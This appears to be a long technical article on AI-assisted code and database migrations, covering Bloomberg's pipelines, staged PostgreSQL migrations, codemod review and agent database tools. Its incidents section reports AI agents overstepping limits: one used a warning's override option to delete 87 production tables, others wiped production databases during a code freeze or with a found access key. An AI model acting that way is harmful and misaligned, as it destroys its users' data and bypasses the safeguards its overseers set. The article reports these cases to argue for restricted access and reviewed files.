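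Bloomberg's pipeline therefore gives the model information from production as well as from the code. Startup logs record which scripts run and on which version of Python, and usage traces record which modules they load. If somebody has recently exported a chart, the trace should include the plug-in. This information also stopped the pipeline from treating test-only imports as requirements. Corchero and colleagues consider it essential, but they haven't measured how much it improved the results.

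In this pipeline, the model carries out the migration, tries to repair it if a check fails, and writes the pull request description. Ordinary code does the rest, including seven validation rules and 12 programs that collect data. The migration tool has about 4,300 lines of this ordinary code, only 230 lines that deal with the model, and about 3,600 lines of prompt templates and reference documents.

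Bloomberg sorted the repositories into groups with similar starting points, which the paper calls archetypes. Three of the archetypes had their own templates. In the easiest of these, 77 of 96 attempts led to a pull request, and in the other two, a little over half did. Most of the failures occurred because the pipeline is designed to stop when it finds something it can't migrate safely, such as several packages in one repository.

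### How far a mistake can travel

The two migrations differ in how soon a check can expose a mistake. In the imagined repository, the first opportunities would be these:

| Mistake | First check likely to catch it |
|---|---|
| The form has no `sources` field | the schema check |
| `sources` leaves out `curve.cpp` | the build, because part of the program is missing |
| `flags` leaves out `-DUSE_CACHE` | possibly none before production, where the program runs more slowly |
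| The packaging file lists `PIL` instead of `pillow` | an attempt to install the package |
| The packaging file leaves out the export plug-in | the first export after deployment |

Corchero and colleagues call this the depth of the feedback loop. For C++, the loop is shallow because a wrong build file usually makes the build fail within the pipeline. The missing cache flag is an exception, since the program still compiles and gives the right answers. For Python, the pipeline ran only packaging checks and a brief test that the program works at all. Many Python mistakes appear only when the affected line runs, so the team that owns the code carries more of the risk.

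One developer told the researchers that a generated change had broken unit tests and suggested running them before opening the pull request, which Bloomberg now plans to do. Running the tests could have caught that mistake, but it would catch the missing plug-in only if a test exports a chart.

### What the owners did

The table covers pull requests that the pipelines opened by April 30, 2026, with their status on June 30.

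| | C++ build files | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate repositories | about 6,700 | about 1,900 |
| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 698 (34.2%) | 31 (10.5%) |
| Rejected | 165 (8.1%) | 64 (21.8%) |
| No decision | 1,176 (57.7%) | 199 (67.7%) |

Owners merged 81% of the C++ pull requests they decided on and 33% of the Python ones. But most pull requests received no decision. The share merged may still rise, since owners were still merging C++ changes at a steady rate two months after the last one arrived.

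The 64 rejected Python pull requests came from 51 repositories, and the owners of 34 of those repositories later completed the migration themselves. In 14 of those 34 cases, they reused most of the generated changes. Developers often started a new pull request because they couldn't add corrections to the bot's branch, so a useful draft with one mistake counted as a rejection.

If those 14 cases counted as successes, the Python rate would be about 15% instead of 10.5%. Counting all 34 would raise it to about 22%, but some of those teams may have migrated without using the draft. There is no matching follow-up for the rejected C++ changes, so the adjusted Python figures can't be compared with the 34.2%.

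### Why the merge rates don't settle the question

It would be easy to conclude that templates made the C++ changes more acceptable. They may have helped, but several other differences could explain the gap:

- The C++ projects fell into a few similar groups, so a fix for one often helped many others. The Python projects fell into 18 groups, with many one-off cases.
- The C++ pipeline built and tested each project before asking for a review.
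- The C++ migration started earlier, so owners had more time to respond.
- A part-time engineer supported reviews of the C++ changes.
- Owners may have seen a new build file as less risky than a new way of packaging and deploying a program.

The two migrations also used different models, though this is unlikely to explain the result. The C++ migration used Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the Python migration later moved to the stronger Opus 4.6 for more complex cases.

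Corchero and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the checks and the similarity of the C++ projects, but note that two migrations are too few to separate the causes. Bloomberg could test the effect of templates more directly by having a model write CMake files for some of the 698 repositories that have already merged files made from templates. Running the same builds and tests on both versions would show whether the templates prevent mistakes, but not whether owners prefer the result.

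Earlier work at Bloomberg is another reason not to credit the method of generation. *User-Centric Deployment of Automated Program Repair at Bloomberg* (Williams, Mechtaev et al., 2023) mentions a refactoring tool that opened unrequested pull requests to remove feature flags. Engineers accepted only 5% to 8% of these pull requests. The tool was probably the one described in *Large scale deployment of libTooling derived tools* (Yenamandra and Romanov, 2023), which used fixed syntax-tree patterns and no language model. When Bloomberg instead placed automatic fixes inside pull requests that engineers were already working on, participants in a small study accepted 74.56% of the fixes.

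At the other extreme, Williams, Evripiotis and colleagues (2026), in *Pomona*, tested an agent that edits code directly. It made small improvements for a team that had chosen to use it and wanted about one pull request a day. The team merged 32 of the agent's 39 pull requests (82.1%), and four of the seven it rejected were duplicates.

| Change | What wrote it | How engineers received it | Accepted |
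|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flag removal | an automated tool, probably with fixed rules | unrequested pull requests | 5–8% |
| Python packaging | a model | unrequested pull requests | 10.5% |
| C++ build files | templates, with values from a model | unrequested pull requests | 34.2% |
| Automatic fixes | analysis and repair tools | suggestions in their own pull requests | 74.56% |
| Small improvements | an agent | about one a day, at the team's request | 82.1% |

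These changes varied too much in size and difficulty to rank the methods. But fixed rules probably had the lowest acceptance rate and an agent the highest, so determinism isn't enough to get a change merged. Whether anyone asked for the change seems to matter a great deal.

Merge rates are an unreliable measure elsewhere too. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected pull requests that coding agents had submitted to open-source projects. Only 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent. Another 31.2% were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection. The share merged can also overstate how well an agent performed, since reviewers had to give feedback or add corrections in 15.4% of the merged cases they examined.

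### The cost of accepting a change

Corchero and colleagues conclude that generating the changes was the easier part, and that the bottleneck was reviewing, testing and deploying them. The pipelines opened pull requests in a few large batches, but the pace of merging did not follow these batches. Neither migration had a deadline or fixed a security problem, so owners had little reason to prioritize it. In *What We Learned Deploying AI within Bloomberg's Engineering Organization* (2025), Lei Zhang, who runs the company's infrastructure engineering, likewise reports that open pull requests and merge times increased after engineers got AI tools.

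The evidence for this bottleneck is strong for C++, where 1,176 tested changes were still waiting for a decision. It is weaker for Python, where the pipeline often stopped before producing a pull request and had opened them for at most 294 of about 1,900 candidate repositories. Some owners may also have ignored the Python changes because they doubted the changes would work, in which case better generation or testing would help.

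The researchers, who also built the system, estimate that migrating a C++ project by hand takes about two working days, and a Python project one or two. At that rate, the 698 merged C++ changes would have replaced nearly 1,400 days of work. The net saving is smaller, because owners spent time on review and deployment and the pipelines took effort to build. Model fees were negligible in comparison.

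People also have to spend time writing templates and special cases. The team found that a group of about 20 repositories or fewer didn't justify its own automation, and recommends giving the owners of those repositories a rough draft to finish. For migrations with a deep feedback loop, it wants to let teams ask for a pull request when they are ready to deploy and check the result.

### Letting models generate but not verify

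As the models improved, Bloomberg had them generate more. The team had spent weeks writing code to work out Python dependencies because earlier models did this unreliably, but newer models could handle many cases without it. The team now reconsiders such code with each new model and keeps whatever makes the pipeline more reproducible or easier to debug.

The team left all verification to ordinary code. A model can repair a file that fails a check, but the code decides whether the repaired file passes. Corchero and colleagues chose this approach because a mistake that gets through could harm hundreds of repositories. These checks can be wrong too, but an engineer has to correct each error only once, as with a faulty rule.

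The rule is based on experience rather than a test. Its weakness is that a fixed check finds only the kinds of mistakes its author anticipated. A model might detect that the chart script loads a plug-in missing from the packaging file, even if no validation rule covers plug-ins. Bloomberg could let a model flag possible problems but not approve anything, which would leave the fixed checks as strict as before. The drawback would be false alarms, which led Spotify to remove its judge.

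## SQL migration files

Long before language models could write SQL, database teams wrote down their changes and reviewed them before running them. They had little choice, because a developer can replace the code in production with a newer copy but can't do the same with a database full of customers' orders. The team has to send the production database instructions that change it in place.

### Ordered files

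An SQL migration file contains those instructions. The files sit in a numbered sequence next to the code, and a tool such as Flyway or Prisma Migrate keeps a table in each database that records which ones have run:

```
migrations/                        recorded in production?
  039_create_refunds.sql           yes
  040_index_orders_by_date.sql     yes
  041_add_currency_code.sql        no
```

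At the next deployment, the migration tool runs file 041 and records that it ran. By then the file has usually run on the developers' databases and on staging, a test version of the production system. Developers can rerun a codemod whenever new code appears, but the tool runs a migration file only once per database, so if 041 contains a mistake, the team has to write file 042 to correct it.

An agent connected to a live database, by contrast, sends a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, so nobody can read the whole sequence beforehand. Its changes also exist only in that database. If the agent adds a column in production to fix an urgent problem, a colleague's migration file that adds the same column will later work everywhere except in production. Agents now create 60% of the new databases at Supabase, a PostgreSQL hosting company, according to *Supabase rebuilds its backend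 for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026).

A reviewer can read all of a schema change because it is made in one place, the table's definition. A data change may alter millions of rows. A team could in principle read every diff that a codemod produces, but nobody is going to read 200 million changed rows, so the `UPDATE` statement is the only part of a data change that a person can inspect in full.

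### A required column on a large table

Suppose a shop keeps 200 million orders in a PostgreSQL table. The `currency` column is optional and holds free text, and the team wants to replace it with a required column called `currency_code`. A model might write this:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN currency_code text;
UPDATE orders SET currency_code = upper(coalesce(currency, 'USD'));
ALTER TABLE orders ALTER COLUMN currency_code SET NOT NULL;
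ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN currency;
```

The second line copies each value in capitals and uses `USD` where the old column is null (empty). All four lines are easy to read and finish immediately on a developer's database with 200 orders, but in production they could take the shop offline for hours.

The reason is locking. According to PostgreSQL's *ALTER TABLE* documentation, the command takes an `ACCESS EXCLUSIVE` lock unless otherwise noted. This is the strictest lock and, according to Postgres Pro's *Explicit Locking*, the only one that blocks a plain `SELECT`. Adding the column takes almost no time because PostgreSQL doesn't have to rewrite the table. But many migration tools run each file as a single transaction, so that it takes effect completely or not at all, and PostgreSQL holds locks until the transaction ends. The first line therefore locks the table, and every customer waits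 while the second line updates 200 million rows. At 20,000 rows a second, that takes nearly three hours. The third line adds another full scan to look for nulls.

Running the four statements separately avoids the long lock but introduces a different failure. The shop stays open during the update, and the application keeps inserting orders without a currency code because it hasn't been changed to fill in the new column. A single such order makes `SET NOT NULL` fail and leaves the migration half finished. If the statement succeeds, the next customer's order fails instead, because it has no currency code.

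### The staged version

A safer migration spreads the same work over several files and two deployments of the application:

```sql
-- 041_add_currency_code.sql
SET lock_timeout = '2s';
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN currency_code text;

-- deploy an application that writes both columns

-- backfill script, repeated for each range of 10,000 ids
UPDATE orders
SET currency_code = upper(coalesce(currency, 'USD'))
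WHERE id BETWEEN 1 AND 10000
  AND currency_code IS NULL;

-- 042_require_currency_code.sql
SET lock_timeout = '2s';
ALTER TABLE orders ADD CONSTRAINT currency_code_required
  NOT NULL currency_code NOT VALID;

-- 043_validate_currency_code.sql
ALTER TABLE orders VALIDATE CONSTRAINT currency_code_required;

-- deploy an application that uses only currency_code

-- 044_drop_currency.sql, some weeks later
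SET lock_timeout = '2s';
ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN currency;
```

The backfill commits after each batch, so it locks only a few thousand rows at a time. The condition `currency_code IS NULL` lets the script resume after an interruption and keeps it from overwriting codes the application has already written.

With `NOT VALID`, PostgreSQL enforces the new constraint on inserts and updates without checking the existing rows. File 043 checks those rows afterwards under a weaker lock.

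| Step | Lock on the table | What has to wait | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the column | `ACCESS EXCLUSIVE` | all reads and writes | a moment |
| Backfill one batch | `ROW EXCLUSIVE` | other changes to the same rows | one batch |
| Add the constraint, not validated | `ACCESS EXCLUSIVE` | all reads and writes | a moment |
| Validate the constraint | `SHARE UPDATE EXCLUSIVE` | other schema changes | a full scan |
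| Drop the old column | `ACCESS EXCLUSIVE` | all reads and writes | a moment |

If a slow report is reading the table, even an `ALTER TABLE` that needs only a momentary lock has to wait, and every later query on the table queues behind it. With `lock_timeout` set to two seconds, the statement fails if it can't get the lock in that time, and the team can try again later.

Apart from the timeouts, the staged version has five statements and the short one has four. Most of the safety comes from how the statements are split into files and when each file runs, which is easy to overlook when reading SQL. For example, if files 042 and 043 are combined and the tool runs the result as one transaction, the strict lock from the first statement lasts through the second statement's scan. Moving file 042 ahead of the backfill is also a mistake, because the constraint applies to any update of an old row.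 Staff would be unable to mark a 2021 order as refunded until the backfill reached it.

PostgreSQL has supported this form of `NOT NULL` only since version 18. *Waiting for PostgreSQL 18* (2025) reproduces the note that accompanied the change, which Álvaro Herrera made in April 2025. On older versions, developers add a `CHECK (currency_code IS NOT NULL)` constraint as `NOT VALID`, validate it, run `SET NOT NULL` and finally drop the check. PostgreSQL skips the scan in the third step because the check already proves that there are no nulls. But developers who combine the last two steps get the scan back:

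```sql
ALTER TABLE orders
  ALTER COLUMN currency_code SET NOT NULL,
  DROP CONSTRAINT currency_code_check;
```

These would take a moment as two separate commands, but joining them with a comma locks the table for a full scan. A user asked PostgreSQL's developers to explain this in the manual, in a thread titled *further clarification*, and the current manual mentions it. A reviewer who didn't know about it would have no reason to question the combined command.

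### Data that the file doesn't contain

Locks at least follow documented rules. Whether the `UPDATE` is correct depends on what people have typed into the `currency` column over the years. A reviewer could ask for a summary before approving the file:

```sql
SELECT currency, count(*) FROM orders GROUP BY currency;
```

| `currency` | Orders |
|---|---|
| `USD` | 141,000,000 |
| null | 52,300,000 |
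| `usd` | 6,600,000 |
| `CAD` | 97,000 |
| `US dollars` | 3,000 |

The last row shows a mistake. The migration would turn `US dollars` into `US DOLLARS`, which satisfies the `NOT NULL` constraint but isn't a currency code. The nulls are harder to judge, because the SQL is the same whether or not `USD` is right for them. `USD` is right if they all date from before the shop sold abroad. But if some came from an import of Canadian orders that left out the currency, the migration will label Canadian prices as American without raising an error. Counting the nulls by delivery country would probably reveal this, but a reviewer has to think of doing it.

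This summary serves the same purpose as a codemod's dry run but gives much less detail. Its five rows summarize 200 million, so a reviewer can spot a problem only if the grouping happens to separate the bad rows from the good ones.

### Why a down migration can't bring data back

Many tools let developers pair each migration with a down migration that reverses it. For file 044, it would be:

```sql
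ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN currency text;
```

Adding a dropped column back does not restore its contents, and the new column starts out null in every row. PostgreSQL hides a dropped column and gradually reclaims the space as rows change, but no ordinary command makes the old values visible again.

Copying the values back from `currency_code` doesn't fully help either, because the migration turned `USD`, `usd` and null into the same code. If the team then learns about the Canadian import, it can no longer tell which orders used to be null and need examining. This is the main reason to wait some weeks before file 044. While both columns exist, one query can find every order whose currency the migration guessed.

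Version control keeps the old text of every source file, so a team can completely undo a bad codemod, even months later. The equivalent for a database is a backup. If a migration drops a column by mistake, restoring last night's backup over the live database would bring the column back but erase today's orders. The team would have to restore the backup as a separate database and copy the column across, which works only if it still has a backup from before the column was dropped.

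Even reversing an added column can destroy data. Dropping `currency_code` five minutes after file 041 runs loses nothing, but dropping it a year later would lose the currency of every order placed since the shop stopped writing the old column.

### Linters and trial runs

A migration linter reads the SQL and warns about known dangers. Squawk, a linter for PostgreSQL, flags statements that take long locks or break running applications. Atlas, a schema management tool, also flags changes that destroy data or may fail depending on the existing rows. *SET NOT NULL*, a page from another linter's documentation, covers almost exactly the statement in the third line of the short migration. It marks the statement as bad because the scan blocks all other operations, and recommends the version with a `CHECK` constraint.

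Linters suit model-written files because a model can read the warning and rewrite the file before anyone reviews it. boringSQL describes dryrun, a tool that offers agents such a check. It reports locks and table rewrites and suggests a safe sequence of steps where one exists. It works from a saved copy of the schema, so the agent doesn't need a database password.

However, a linter that checks only the migration file can't determine whether `orders` has 200 rows or 200 million, so it may warn in either case. It also can't detect the Canadian import.

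A trial run on a copy of production can test a migration against real data. *Review schema-change branches against a production snapshot without reloading it* (2026) demonstrates this with a tool called retrofit. The demonstration applies a proposed migration to a snapshot of a production database, tries out the change, and runs the down migration to restore the snapshot. One of the three proposals drops a column, which is against policy, so the tool rejects it before running anything.

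On such a copy, the short migration would take three hours, which should worry any reviewer, but it would succeed. No customers are using the copy, so the lock blocks nobody and no order arrives without a currency code while the migration runs. The trial shows how long the migration takes and whether it works on yesterday's data, but not how it behaves on a live database while customers are placing orders.

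Checks on the live database can also go out of date before the change happens. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) compared ways of guarding database writes that agents propose. For one small model, Phi-4-mini, 35.9% of 1,152 proposed writes were unsafe when applied directly. A preflight check left the share at 35.9%, presumably because the data could change between the check and the write. Serializable transactions, which make the database behave as if transactions ran one after another, reduced it to zero. A null count from Monday is therefore weak evidence about the data on Friday. The validation in file 043 is more reliable because the constraint already blocks new nulls by then.

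### How well models write migrations

No published study seems to measure how often models write the staged version rather than the short one, or how often their migrations would lock a busy table. The available studies cover related tasks, and their results are not reassuring.

*When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) reports a small test in which Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra wrote SQL to insert or update data. The data had to follow six rules that the schema didn't declare, such as that a key must be unique. When the prompt didn't mention the rules either, none of the 60 statements checked for a violation. The models would have had to guess that the rules existed. The paper concludes that such rules belong in the database, which can enforce them no matter who writes the SQL. In the currency example, the database could require codes to have exactly three capital letters. This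 would reject `US DOLLARS` but not a Canadian order labelled `USD`.

Models can also lose data while moving it. In *AptMQL-Bench* (2026), an agent writes a Python script that moves data from SQLite into MongoDB, a database that stores documents instead of tables. The agent may miss some columns of a wide table or drop a whole table as obsolete. A second script flags every original value it can't find in the new database. A reviewer separates real losses from deliberate changes, then has the agent correct the design and rerun the migration. As with the currency summary, the reviewer reads a short list of exceptions instead of all the data. But an agent also writes the checking script, so that script may repeat a misunderstanding from the first one.

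Converting database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL differs from changing a schema, but it also requires a model to write SQL that runs. *A Hybrid Dependency-Aware Framework for Task Decomposition and Dynamic Agent Generation* (2026) describes a pipeline that produced new versions of 623 out of 1,006 Oracle files. Of these, 380 ran without errors (38% of the original files), though a script that runs can still do the wrong thing. In another study of the same conversion, *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026), a program that copied the most similar known answer did better than every system based on a language model. Much of this code is repetitive, which suits copying and would probably suit fixed rules too.

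Models also tend to write for the most common database rather than the one in use. Yugabyte, which sells a distributed database compatible with PostgreSQL, ran more than 350 evaluations across 17 model configurations. According to *Benchmarking AI Coding Agents for Distributed SQL*, the models wrote ordinary PostgreSQL unless they received a file of instructions about Yugabyte's product. Yugabyte has an interest in this result, but the problem is plausible even within PostgreSQL, since file 042 is valid in version 18 but causes a syntax error in version 17.

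### Tools that make an agent prepare the change first

Several database companies now build a preparation step into the tools they give to agents. Neon, another PostgreSQL host, can create a branch of a database, which is a copy that shares storage with the original until one of them changes. Its server for agents has separate commands to prepare and complete a migration. In an example from Neon, a user asks Claude Code to add a column. The agent prepares the migration on a temporary branch, checks the result there and asks whether to apply it to production, and the user replies "yeah do it".

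This is much safer than an agent that runs `ALTER TABLE` on production straight away, but it is weaker than a reviewed file in two ways. First, the agent's request for approval lists the migration's ID, the branch and the result, but not the SQL, so the user approves a description. Second, if the user approves, the model must send back "the exact SQL from prepare step", according to a copy of Neon's tool descriptions published by RNWY. The project's developer notes, hosted in copy by Glama, explain that the server keeps nothing in memory between the two commands, so it relies on the model to return the same text and to wait for the user's answer. A model will nearly always copy four lines correctly, but a file in version control doesn't depend on the model copying it.

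At Supabase, a developer or agent edits a file that describes the desired schema. An ordinary program compares it with the current schema and writes the SQL migration, which people review before applying. This process requires the program to detect every change. Valleteau and Xie (2026), in *Declarative Schemas 2.0 with pg-delta*, admit that Supabase's earlier tool ignored some kinds of changes, so users had to read every generated migration line by line to find what was missing. As with sites that a codemod misses, the omitted changes didn't appear in the text under review. The new version includes changes to permissions and to the policies that decide which rows a user can see, where an omission could expose private data.

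Comparing schemas also can't produce the whole currency migration. A comparison would produce the `ADD COLUMN` and the `DROP COLUMN`, but a person or a model would have to supply the `UPDATE`, because neither schema shows that the new column should take its values from the old one.

Prisma, a database toolkit for JavaScript and TypeScript, has an option called `--create-only` that writes the migration file without running it. Mintlify's *prisma migrate* gives an example of the warning Prisma prints before a destructive change, which reports that a column "still contains 42 non-null values". The count comes from whichever database the developer is connected to, so a low number from a test database doesn't show how many values the column holds in production.

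In Prisma 8, which was still a release candidate in October 2026, every migration specifies the schema version it starts from and will not run on a database in any other state (Madden, 2026, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*). Each operation has a check that runs before it, another that runs after it, and a label such as "additive" or "destructive". A team could have its CI system require a second reviewer for any destructive operation. The checks confirm the database's structure, such as that a column called `phone` now exists, but would not detect errors in the data, such as a wrong currency.

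### Agents that damaged production databases

Madden, who works for Prisma, describes an agent that had to change one field in a schema while its settings pointed at the production database. A warning stopped the command, but the error message included the option that overrides the warning, so the agent used it and deleted 87 tables. A migration file would have contained 87 `DROP TABLE` statements for a one-field change, which a reviewer would almost certainly have noticed before the file ran.

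In the best-known incident, in July 2025, an agent on the app-building platform Replit wiped a production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent could have ignored a rule requiring a reviewed file for every change just as it ignored the freeze, unless it had also lost direct access to the database.

In July 2026, an agent destroyed a database while preparing a migration. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that a developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's production database at Supabase and let it run commands on its own. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares schemas. To make the comparison, this version of Prisma empties a "shadow" database and then replays all the migration files in it. The agent gave Prisma the production database's address for the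 shadow database, so Prisma emptied the production database.

Prisma emptied all 22 tables and rebuilt the schema from an outdated set of files. Two tables disappeared because the old files didn't include them. The developer recovered much of the data from backups and other sources, and the site was only a personal project. But reviewing the migration file couldn't have prevented the loss, because the file didn't exist yet. Prisma 8 removes this danger by comparing two descriptions of the schema without connecting to a database.

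Prisma already had a safeguard against agents at the time, but it covered a different command, `prisma migrate reset --force`. Prisma says that since August 2025 its tool has detected common coding agents and blocked them from running this command until the user consents. The agent records that consent by setting an environment variable. This should prevent accidents, but an agent could set the variable without asking.

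In a fourth case, the agent doesn't seem to have been working on the database. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) adds that the agent had found an access key in the code during a routine task, and that the backups were lost too. Reviewing migrations wouldn't have prevented the deletion, but keeping the key out of the code would have. Storing the backups where that key gave no access would have limited the damage.

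All four agents could change production directly. A migration file makes it practical to remove that ability, because an agent can write the file and test it on a copy without access to the real database. PostgreSQL supports this division, since only a table's owner can alter it. The team can give the agent a read-only role that owns nothing and let the deployment system apply approved files as the owner. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) uses a simpler method, a read-only connection, so the database rejects any write the model attempts. The paper rightly calls this more reliable than an instruction in the prompt. A restricted role is safer than a read-only connection, because SQL sent over the connection can sometimes turn off read-only mode.

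Prisma plans to offer a similar arrangement as a service. Madden describes a runner that will test a migration on a copy of the production database, take a backup and then apply the file. The agent will have only a token to request these steps. With either arrangement, a person still has to approve the file, because an agent that can merge its own pull requests can drop a table by writing a migration and waiting for the next deployment.

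## Reading the rule compared with reading the diffs

Someone reviewing a data migration has to rely on the SQL, but someone reviewing a codemod can read the rule, read the diffs it produces, and run tests. Each of these checks exposes different mistakes.

### A thousand logging calls

Suppose a company runs the rule that changes `logging.warn` to `logging.warning` on all its Python code, and the rule changes 1,000 calls. One of them is the call in `forestry.py`, where `logging` is a `HarvestMonitor` object with no method called `warning`. Like any over-match, this mistake appears in the diffs:

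```diff
-logging.warn(crew)
+logging.warning(crew)
```

But it looks much like the other 999. Git normally prints three lines of context around a change, so if `logging = HarvestMonitor()` is further up the file, the only hint is that the call passes `crew` where most calls pass a message.

The calls that the rule missed appear in no diff. To find them, a reviewer needs a count of the sites that doesn't depend on the rule. Searching for `logging.warn(` would be useless, because the rule has already changed every call that fits. A broader search for `warn(` might find 260 lines:

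| Remaining code | Lines | Should the rule have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| `warnings.warn(...)` | 150 | no, it belongs to another module |
| `log.warn(...)` | 80 | yes |
| `warn(...)` after a direct import | 12 | yes |
| other functions with names ending in "warn" | 18 | no |

The rule therefore missed 92 calls. It correctly changed 999 of 1,091 calls (92% recall), and 999 of its 1,000 changes were correct (99.9% precision). Someone who read all 1,000 diffs might have noticed the one wrong change but would have seen none of the missed calls. Even the broader search misses code like `on_error=logging.warn`, which passes the function without calling it.

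Tests can expose both kinds of mistake. The old logging functions still work, but Python issues a deprecation warning when a program calls them, and a team can configure its tests to treat these warnings as errors. Any missed call that a test reaches will then fail, and so will the forestry call. However, programs mostly log warnings in unusual situations, which tests often don't cover.

The rule is the best place to look for a mistake about what the change should include. Its pattern starts with `logging.`, so a reader might ask about calls made through other loggers, whereas someone who read only the diffs could find a thousand of them correct and have no reason to ask.

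### Where earlier mistakes were visible

The mistakes in the earlier cases also differ in where a reviewer could have found them.

| Mistake | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| SemOpt's rule for `empty()` inverts the condition | the rule, or any diff |
| SPELL's script drops Fernet's protection against tampering | the rule, to someone who knows both libraries, or a test with an altered message |
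| Semgrep's timeout fix adds a second timeout to some two-line calls | the diff of such a call |
| A Comby rule deletes `nil` checks that Go pointers need | the diff, once the reviewer looks up the variable's type |
| Java transforms find nothing to change in 72 broken projects | the compiler |
| DoorDash's agents leave a flag's parameter in some functions | a search for the parameter |
| The kernel's new functions rely on a backwards overflow check | running the kernel, or reading the helper definition |
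| A migration labels Canadian orders as `USD` | a query that groups the orders by country |

These examples aren't a representative sample, so they don't show which kind of mistake is most common. But a reviewer could read every line of the change and still miss the last four mistakes, because the evidence is in other code or in the data.

### The cost of reading

A simple model gives a rough idea of when a codemod saves reading. If a change affects N sites and the average diff has d lines, reading every diff costs N × d lines. Reading a codemod of L lines and a sample of s diffs costs L + s × d. The codemod is therefore less to read when

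N > s + L / d

A reviewer who reads every diff for a change at 1,000 sites, with four lines per diff, reads 4,000 lines. Reading a 34-line transform and 60 sampled diffs takes 274 lines, about 7% as many. Transforms in the experiment by Cummins and colleagues averaged 34 lines. The table shows the break-even point for codemods of different lengths, also assuming 60 samples and four-line diffs.

| Codemod | Lines | Break-even number of sites |
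|---|---|---|
| Comby's logging rule | 2 | about 61 |
| Average transform in Meta's experiment | 34 | about 69 |
| Coccinelle script for the Linux kernel | 124 | 91 |
| Spotify's script for Maven files | 20,000 | 5,060 |

Unless the codemod is very long, the size of the sample matters more than the length of the code. This holds even if a line of the transform takes five times as long to read as a line of a diff, in which case the 34 lines count as 170 and the break-even point rises from 69 sites to 103. Nobody seems to have measured this ratio, which must depend a lot on the reader and the language.

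The model leaves out the search for missed sites, which adds 260 lines in the logging example. Direct editing needs the same search, so the omission doesn't favor either method. The model also leaves out corrections, where a codemod has an advantage. If somebody adds an exclusion to the rule, the reviewer can compare dry runs from before and after the change. If the exclusion removes 12 edits and leaves the other 988 unchanged, the reviewer only has to check 12 diffs.

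Most of the saving comes from sampling, though, and a reviewer can sample a model's direct edits too. Sixty of those diffs come to 240 lines, compared with 274 for the transform and its sample. Whether the extra 34 lines are worth reading depends on how much a reviewer can learn from them and the sample about the 940 unread diffs.

### What a clean sample shows

If a share p of the edits is wrong, the chance that 60 randomly chosen edits are all correct is about (1 − p)<sup>60</sup>.

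| Share of edits that are wrong | Bad edits in 1,000 | Chance that all 60 samples are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 55% |
| 3% | 30 | 16% |
| 5% | 50 | 4.6% |
| 10% | 100 | 0.2% |

A reviewer who finds no mistakes in 60 samples can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 5%. That still allows about 50 bad edits in 1,000. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 samples. To be 95% confident that there are no bad edits, the reviewer would have to read 950 of the 1,000 diffs.

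This assumes that the reviewer recognizes every mistake in the sample. If they notice only half, the same clean result is consistent with an error rate of nearly 10%, or about 100 bad edits. The forestry call has only a 6% chance of being in the sample, and even then it is easy to overlook.

Direct edits and a codemod can average the same number of mistakes but distribute them differently. Suppose a model edits 1,000 sites directly, with an independent 5% chance of a mistake at each. It will usually leave between 36 and 64 bad edits, and finding one does little to help a reviewer locate the others. If a codemod's rule instead has a 5% chance of being wrong everywhere, it produces either no bad edits or 1,000. The average is still 50, but a reviewer can detect the faulty rule from a single sampled diff.

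Real cases are less extreme. A model that edits code directly can repeat a mistake wherever it misreads the same construct, and most faulty rules are wrong at only some of their sites. A random sample is likely to miss these partial faults. For example, if a rule goes wrong only on calls that span two lines, and 10 of its 1,000 edits are to such calls, a random sample of 60 edits will miss all 10 more than half the time.

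### Grouping diffs by shape

A codemod engine applies a rule the same way to all code with the same relevant features. Wrong edits usually come from some feature of the code, such as a line break, a nested call or an unexpected type, and the rule will probably repeat the mistake wherever that feature appears. So a reviewer can learn more from a few diffs of each code pattern than from many diffs of the most common one.

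For the logging rule, an ordinary program could group the 1,000 edits by what the call passes and whether the file imports `logging`:

| What the call passes | Does the file import `logging`? | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| a string | yes | 720 |
| a string and other values | yes | 262 |
| a variable | yes | 17 |
| a variable | no | 1 |

A reviewer who reads five diffs from each of the larger groups, plus the one that is alone in its group, reads 16 in total and is certain to see the forestry call. This works only because the grouping takes imports into account. If the program had grouped the edits only by what the call passes, the forestry call would have been in a group of 18, and a sample of five would have included it 28% of the time. Separating the wrongly deleted `nil` checks in Go from the correctly deleted ones would require grouping by type, because the lines look identical. Reading the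 rule can suggest how to group the edits. For example, a pattern that names `logging` without checking the import is a reason to group by imports.

Grouping doesn't entirely replace a random sample, because the reviewer may not think to group by the feature that matters. Sixteen diffs chosen by shape and 60 chosen at random would still be far fewer than 1,000.

The same uniformity makes an overlooked flaw damaging. A rule that inverts a condition will do so at all 1,000 matches, whereas a model editing the code directly would probably have got most of them right.

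Some old evidence suggests that grouping helps people less than expected. *Cluster-Based Find and Replace* (Miller and Marshall, 2004) described a text editor that sorted matches into groups by features such as capitalization and nearby text, so that users could replace a whole group at once. User studies suggested that this made people faster on some tasks but no more accurate, though Miller and Marshall had expected it to improve both speed and accuracy. In trials of early versions, people opened every group to check whether its members belonged together, and found descriptions of the groups' shared features unhelpful.

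Confirming matches one at a time also has problems. Miller and Marshall point out that when most answers are "yes", bored users start pressing the key without thinking. Replacing everything at once is risky because the search pattern may match text that should stay the same. One of these methods apparently produced the phrase "arjpgicial turf" on a website that had switched its images from TIFF to JPEG. Code has more reliable features for grouping matches than ordinary text does, so grouping may work better for codemods, but nobody seems to have tested this.

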